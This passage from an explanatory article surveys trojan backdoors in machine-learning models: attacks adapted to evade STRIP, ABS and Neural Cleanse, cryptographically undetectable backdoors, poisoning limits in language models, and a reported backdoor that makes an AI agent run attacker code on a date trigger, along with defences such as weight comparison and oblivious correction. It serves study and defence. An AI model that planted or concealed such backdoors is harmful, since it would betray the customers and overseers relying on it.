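Pang and colleagues also adapted their most flexible attack to each of four defences, including adversarial retraining, STRIP and ABS, and it did much better against all of them. With a 6 by 6 pixel trigger, the share of triggered images that STRIP caught fell by more than 85 percentage points. The attack on adversarial retraining broke the assumption that a delivered model isn't yet robust. If the model is already robust, further adversarial training changes little and the trojan can remain.

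Combining defences might make such attacks harder, because an attack that avoids one defence may be easier for another to find. In the abstract of *TROJANZOO*, a December 2020 version of the study, Pang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that combining complementary defences makes them significantly more robust. Their evidence is one example, in which ABS reported a trojan in a model whose trojan had been adapted to avoid STRIP.

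The attacker had prepared only for STRIP, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the attacker expected both defences. ABS reported all ten classes as targets, although the attacker had chosen one, so the customer would have known to distrust the model but not which label the attacker had targeted.

Another experiment in the same version shows how defences can work against each other. Pang and colleagues repaired a trojaned model by retraining it on images that carried the trigger but were correctly labelled. Neural Cleanse then rated the model as clean, but for every class, ABS found a small pattern that made the model assign about 94% of images to that class. Before the repair, ABS had found such a pattern only for the attacker's target class.

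Pan and Mishra also tried combining defences by pruning the model before scanning it. The average accuracy of Neural Cleanse barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.4%, while that of ABS fell from 77.1% to 74.8%. Their merged trojan had already survived pruning, so the scanners still had much the same trojan to find. Pruning also removed some of the suspicious neurons that ABS looks for.

The final version of TrojanZoo omits the test of STRIP with ABS and lists combined defences as a direction for future research.

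## What a customer cannot verify about a delivered model

A provider may say that it used adversarial training, and its model may well resist PGD. But if the provider could be the attacker, the customer learns very little from this about whether the model contains a trojan. Weng and colleagues' networks still had working trojans after honest adversarial training on poisoned data, and a dishonest provider has more ways to insert one.

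### A trojaned model that passes a robustness test

In *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers that resist evasion attacks only while the trigger is absent. The trigger removes this robustness without itself changing the label, so a small perturbation can then change the label.

On handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, these models were as accurate as honestly trained robust ones, on both clean images and images altered by PGD. The robustness test misses the trigger, a white patch that usually lies far outside the perturbation budget. In most tests, the attack worked almost every time. Neural Cleanse had false negative rates of 84%, 88% and 100% on the three datasets, because this trigger doesn't force any label.

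### Two kinds of undetectability

A better test might catch this particular trojan, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some trojans would escape every efficient test if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their example is a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the provider keeps a secret key and can use it to find a very slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the classifier approve it. The provider could then sell these changes to applicants.

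In the formal definition, the provider has one algorithm that produces a model and a key, and another that uses the key to turn an input into a nearby one with the opposite label. Let A be any test the customer might run, with an output of 1 if it reports a trojan. The trojan is undetectable if, for every efficient A,

| P(A outputs 1 on a trojaned model) - P(A outputs 1 on an honest model) | ≤ a negligible number

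"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter similar to key length. "Negligible" means the number shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. An efficient scanner that flagged 30% of these trojaned models would therefore also flag about 30% of honest ones.

A trojan is black-box undetectable if no test limited to sending inputs and reading outputs can detect it, and white-box undetectable if even tests that can read the architecture and every weight fail to detect it. White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve because the trojan must evade every scanner that examines weights.

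### Hiding a trojan from queries

The black-box result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers can build digital signatures from any such function. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one.

The trojaned model gives the same answers as the honest model unless the input contains a valid signature. The customer would have to forge a signature to notice any difference through queries. The proof holds for every training procedure, including adversarial training.

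If, for illustration, one input in 2¹²⁸ activates the trojan, a customer who tries a trillion random inputs has about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of finding one that does. A guided search doesn't help either, because the outputs don't show when the search is getting closer.

This kind of trojan also resists copying. Someone who sees many signed inputs still can't sign a new one, whereas anyone who sees a yellow Post-it note fool a sign detector can use the same trigger.

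A customer who has the weights is better off than one who can only query the model, because the backdoored network contains a signature checker that Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise. The customer might find the checker and reject the model, but still couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor.

### Hiding a trojan in random weights

The white-box proof covers a simpler kind of network, with a single hidden layer. The trainer picks that layer's weights at random and trains only the final layer. In the main version, each hidden neuron outputs the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs.

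A dishonest provider runs this procedure faithfully on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers, which look like ordinary draws from a bell curve but contain a pattern along one secret direction. Moving an input along that direction reverses the sign of every hidden neuron's output almost exactly. Suppose two neurons output 0.3 and -0.8, with final weights of 2 and 1. The total is 0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2, so the model refuses the loan. After the move, the total is -0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, so the model approves the loan.

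Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody can detect this if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, can't be solved efficiently. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. Anyone with a scanner that could detect it could take a batch of numbers of unknown origin, train a final layer on top of them and run the scanner on the result to find out whether the numbers contain the hidden pattern. Recognising that pattern is at least as hard as solving the lattice problems, so the scanner would also provide a way to solve them efficiently.

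A second version uses neurons that output zero for negative sums, as in most image networks. Its proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint signal that involves only a few of many noisy variables, is infeasible. Nobody has proved either version's assumption, and an efficient algorithm for either problem would remove the guarantee of the version that relies on it.

### What this means for a claim of robustness

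A perfect form of adversarial training would produce a model whose labels no small perturbation could change. If an undetectable trojan exists for that method, a provider can instead deliver a model in which every input has a small perturbation that changes its label, but only the holder of the trojan's key can find these perturbations. No efficient test could then tell this model from the perfect one, including PGD with any practical number of steps and starting points.

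How far this result applies depends on the customer's access. If the customer can only send queries, it applies to every robust training method, because the signature trojan works with any of them. If the customer has the weights, the proof covers only the networks with random hidden layers, though their final layer can be trained by any method, including ones designed for provable robustness. The proof doesn't show that a provider could hide a trojan in the weights of an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

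A customer with the weights can sometimes calculate a proof of robustness, for example with interval bound propagation. A sound proof rules out every trigger within its perturbation budget, planted or not. It does not cover larger triggers, and training with interval bound propagation strengthened the patch trojans that Weng and colleagues tested.

### Limits of the theorem

Cryptographic methods let a provider prove that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. Such a proof wouldn't expose the white-box trojan, because the provider does run the agreed program and tampers only with its random numbers. The customer also has to control those numbers. It could supply them, demand proof that the provider drew them properly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly.

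A customer who wants proof of adversarial training would have to fix the code, data, perturbation budget and random numbers in advance. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The approach also suits only a provider that rents out computers, because a customer who is paying for expertise as well has no agreed program to check the training against.

Fine-tuning doesn't reliably help either. Most signature trojans survive it because the signature checker stays inactive on every input the customer can produce and so receives no gradient, like the inactive neurons that made fine-tuning fail against some ordinary trojans. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a provider can rewrite any network so that gradient descent doesn't change it at all, though a customer would probably notice that the model never learns the new task. They leave open whether the white-box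 trojans can survive fine-tuning.

The theorem also assumes an attacker with more power than a data poisoner. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who acts only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get this kind of secrecy. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the triggers, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises them too. If the rule behind the triggers is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it by poisoning the data.

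Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The defender needs the weights and a labelled sample of triggered and ordinary inputs, which a customer would rarely have before an incident. The result therefore gives some reassurance to a customer who trusts the provider but not the data, and none against a provider who edits the weights.

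### Attempts to extend the proof to modern image networks

In May 2026, two teams tried to achieve white-box undetectability in networks that people use in practice. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, worked with ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets. Their trojan strengthens a direction that the network has already learned for telling two classes apart, so it adds little that looks foreign. They conjecture that nobody can detect it in practice but have no proof, which would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed. They also assume that the customer has no clean version of the model.

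The table shows five of their 16 tests. Each trigger is meant to make the model label images of one class as another, and the figures are the share of triggered images that received the target label. Clipping limits the size of the largest weights. For both pruning and clipping, the team let clean accuracy fall by at most about 5%.

| Network and labels | Honest model | Trojaned model | After pruning | After clipping |
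|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| ResNet18, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 100% | 73% |
| ResNet18, lymphocytes to debris (tissue) | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% |
| ViT, car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| ViT, lymphocyte to monocyte (blood cells) | 25% | 98% | 44% | 78% |

Eggen and colleagues' conclusion that no defence removed the trojan without making the model unusable is too strong for two of these rows. Clipping reduced the tissue trojan's success rate to 35%. The same images fooled the clean model 27% of the time, so clipping removed about seven eighths of the trojan's effect. Pruning removed about three quarters of the effect in the last row. In the car-to-truck test, the trojan added little, because the perturbation fooled the clean model almost as often.

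The team also fine-tuned the models for five passes over the data. They report that the trojans stayed effective, but show these results only as graphs. They accept that enough fine-tuning would remove any trojan because it eventually amounts to retraining. Neural Cleanse missed the trojan in all 16 tests, but this is weak evidence of undetectability, since each trigger was designed for one class and Neural Cleanse is known to be poor at detecting such triggers. A customer might also have noticed that some ResNet18 models lost clean accuracy, by up to nine percentage points on the tissue images, whereas the transformers lost at most three.

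Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, give a proof of undetectability for backdoors in pretrained image classifiers, based on sparse PCA. But the proof compares the trojaned model with a copy of the honest model that has random noise added to some of its weights, not with the honest model itself. They argue that this is fair because the noise hardly changes the model's predictions, so a detector that rejected the noisy copy would be rejecting a clean model. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training wouldn't produce such weights. A customer who has the original weights can also refuse any model that differs from them. The guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the proof gives no figure for a layer of any particular size.

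In experiments, the attack succeeded 93% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 61% to 75% of the time on traffic signs. Three detectors distinguished trojaned models from noisy clean ones with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The trigger could change each pixel value by up to 24/255, three times the usual limit in adversarial training, so a standard robustness test wouldn't cover it.

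After 20 passes of fine-tuning on 1% of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9% for a ResNet-18 trained on traffic signs, but stayed at 99% or above for two of the three CIFAR-10 networks. Choudhary and colleagues recommend that researchers put more effort into defences that don't need to detect a trojan first.

### Removing a trojan without detecting it

Such defences exist for some simple problems. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser and colleagues, compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The customer queries the model on random related inputs, never on the suspicious input itself, and works out the answer from the results.

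For a linear function, the method goes as follows:

1. Draw two random points that lie on a straight line with the suspicious input. Each point, taken alone, must look like an ordinary random input.
2. Ask the model for its answers at both points.
3. Extend the line through the two answers back to the suspicious input.
4. Repeat with other lines and take the median.

Suppose the two points are 4 and 6 units from the suspicious input, and the model outputs 10 and 13 there. The output rises by 1.5 per unit of distance, so the value at the suspicious input should be 10 - 4 * 1.5 = 4. The customer never queries the model at the suspicious input itself, so the estimate is unaffected if an attacker has made the model output 20 there. The attacker can't corrupt the outputs at a majority of random points without lowering the model's overall accuracy, which the customer can measure. Randomized smoothing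 lacks this protection because it only queries nearby points.

The weakness is that extrapolation magnifies errors. If each answer in the example can be off by 0.1, the extrapolated value can be off by 0.5. Errors grow more when there are many input variables. To guarantee an answer within 1 unit for a function of 100 variables, the basic method needs a model accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs. An improved version reduces this growth somewhat, if the noise in the true labels isn't malicious.

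Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the approach works when the true labels are close to one of three kinds of function:

- Linear functions, with inputs spread evenly over a bounded convex region. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables, and the basic method needs no labelled data.
- Polynomials. Errors grow much faster here, roughly as the number of variables raised to a power proportional to the polynomial's degree.
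- "Fourier-heavy" functions of yes-or-no inputs, which are sums of a limited number of simple patterns, each with a substantial weight. They include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.

For Fourier-heavy functions, the customer can build a new model instead of correcting one answer at a time. Any accurate model, trojaned or not, must contain the patterns that have large weights in the true function. The customer queries the delivered model to find those patterns, then re-estimates their weights from its own clean data. The new model is almost the same whichever accurate model the provider delivered.

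All these methods need only queries, so they would work on a hosted model. They make assumptions about the data, including that the attacker does not control it, but none about the model. However, nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or the right answers to prompts are close to any of these functions. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on real models.

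### Comparing a model with its original weights

Many delivered models start from a published one, and a customer who can obtain the original has a much easier task than the theorems assume. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated a trojan called Lazarus that required editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons and no retraining. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the edited model passes standard safety evaluations, but a trigger such as a change of date can make it download and run an attacker's code. Microsoft hasn't seen criminals use the technique.

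The researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual weights when asked to look for them, but reliable detection required comparing them with the original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, while an implant like this one makes large changes to a few. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, warned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

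Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base model, before deployment and after each update. This guards against tampering between the developer and the customer, including by someone who has broken into the customer's storage. If the provider claims to have changed nothing, any difference is a reason to reject the model.

Comparing the delivered weights with the original model's is less useful when the provider was hired to change the model. Adversarial training and fine-tuning on poisoned data both alter weights throughout the network, so a trojan learned during either wouldn't stand out as a few large edits. The customer could compare the delivered model with an honestly trained version, but would have to train that version itself. If the provider trained the model from scratch, there is no original to compare it with. If the original publisher planted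 the trojan, the two sets of weights will match.

Even a complete check of the weights can miss part of a trojan. The HAMLOCK attack, for example, is split between the model and the chip that runs it. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the model alone misclassified fewer than 1% of images containing the trigger, while the simplest version of the full attack, run on the altered chip, misclassified all of them.
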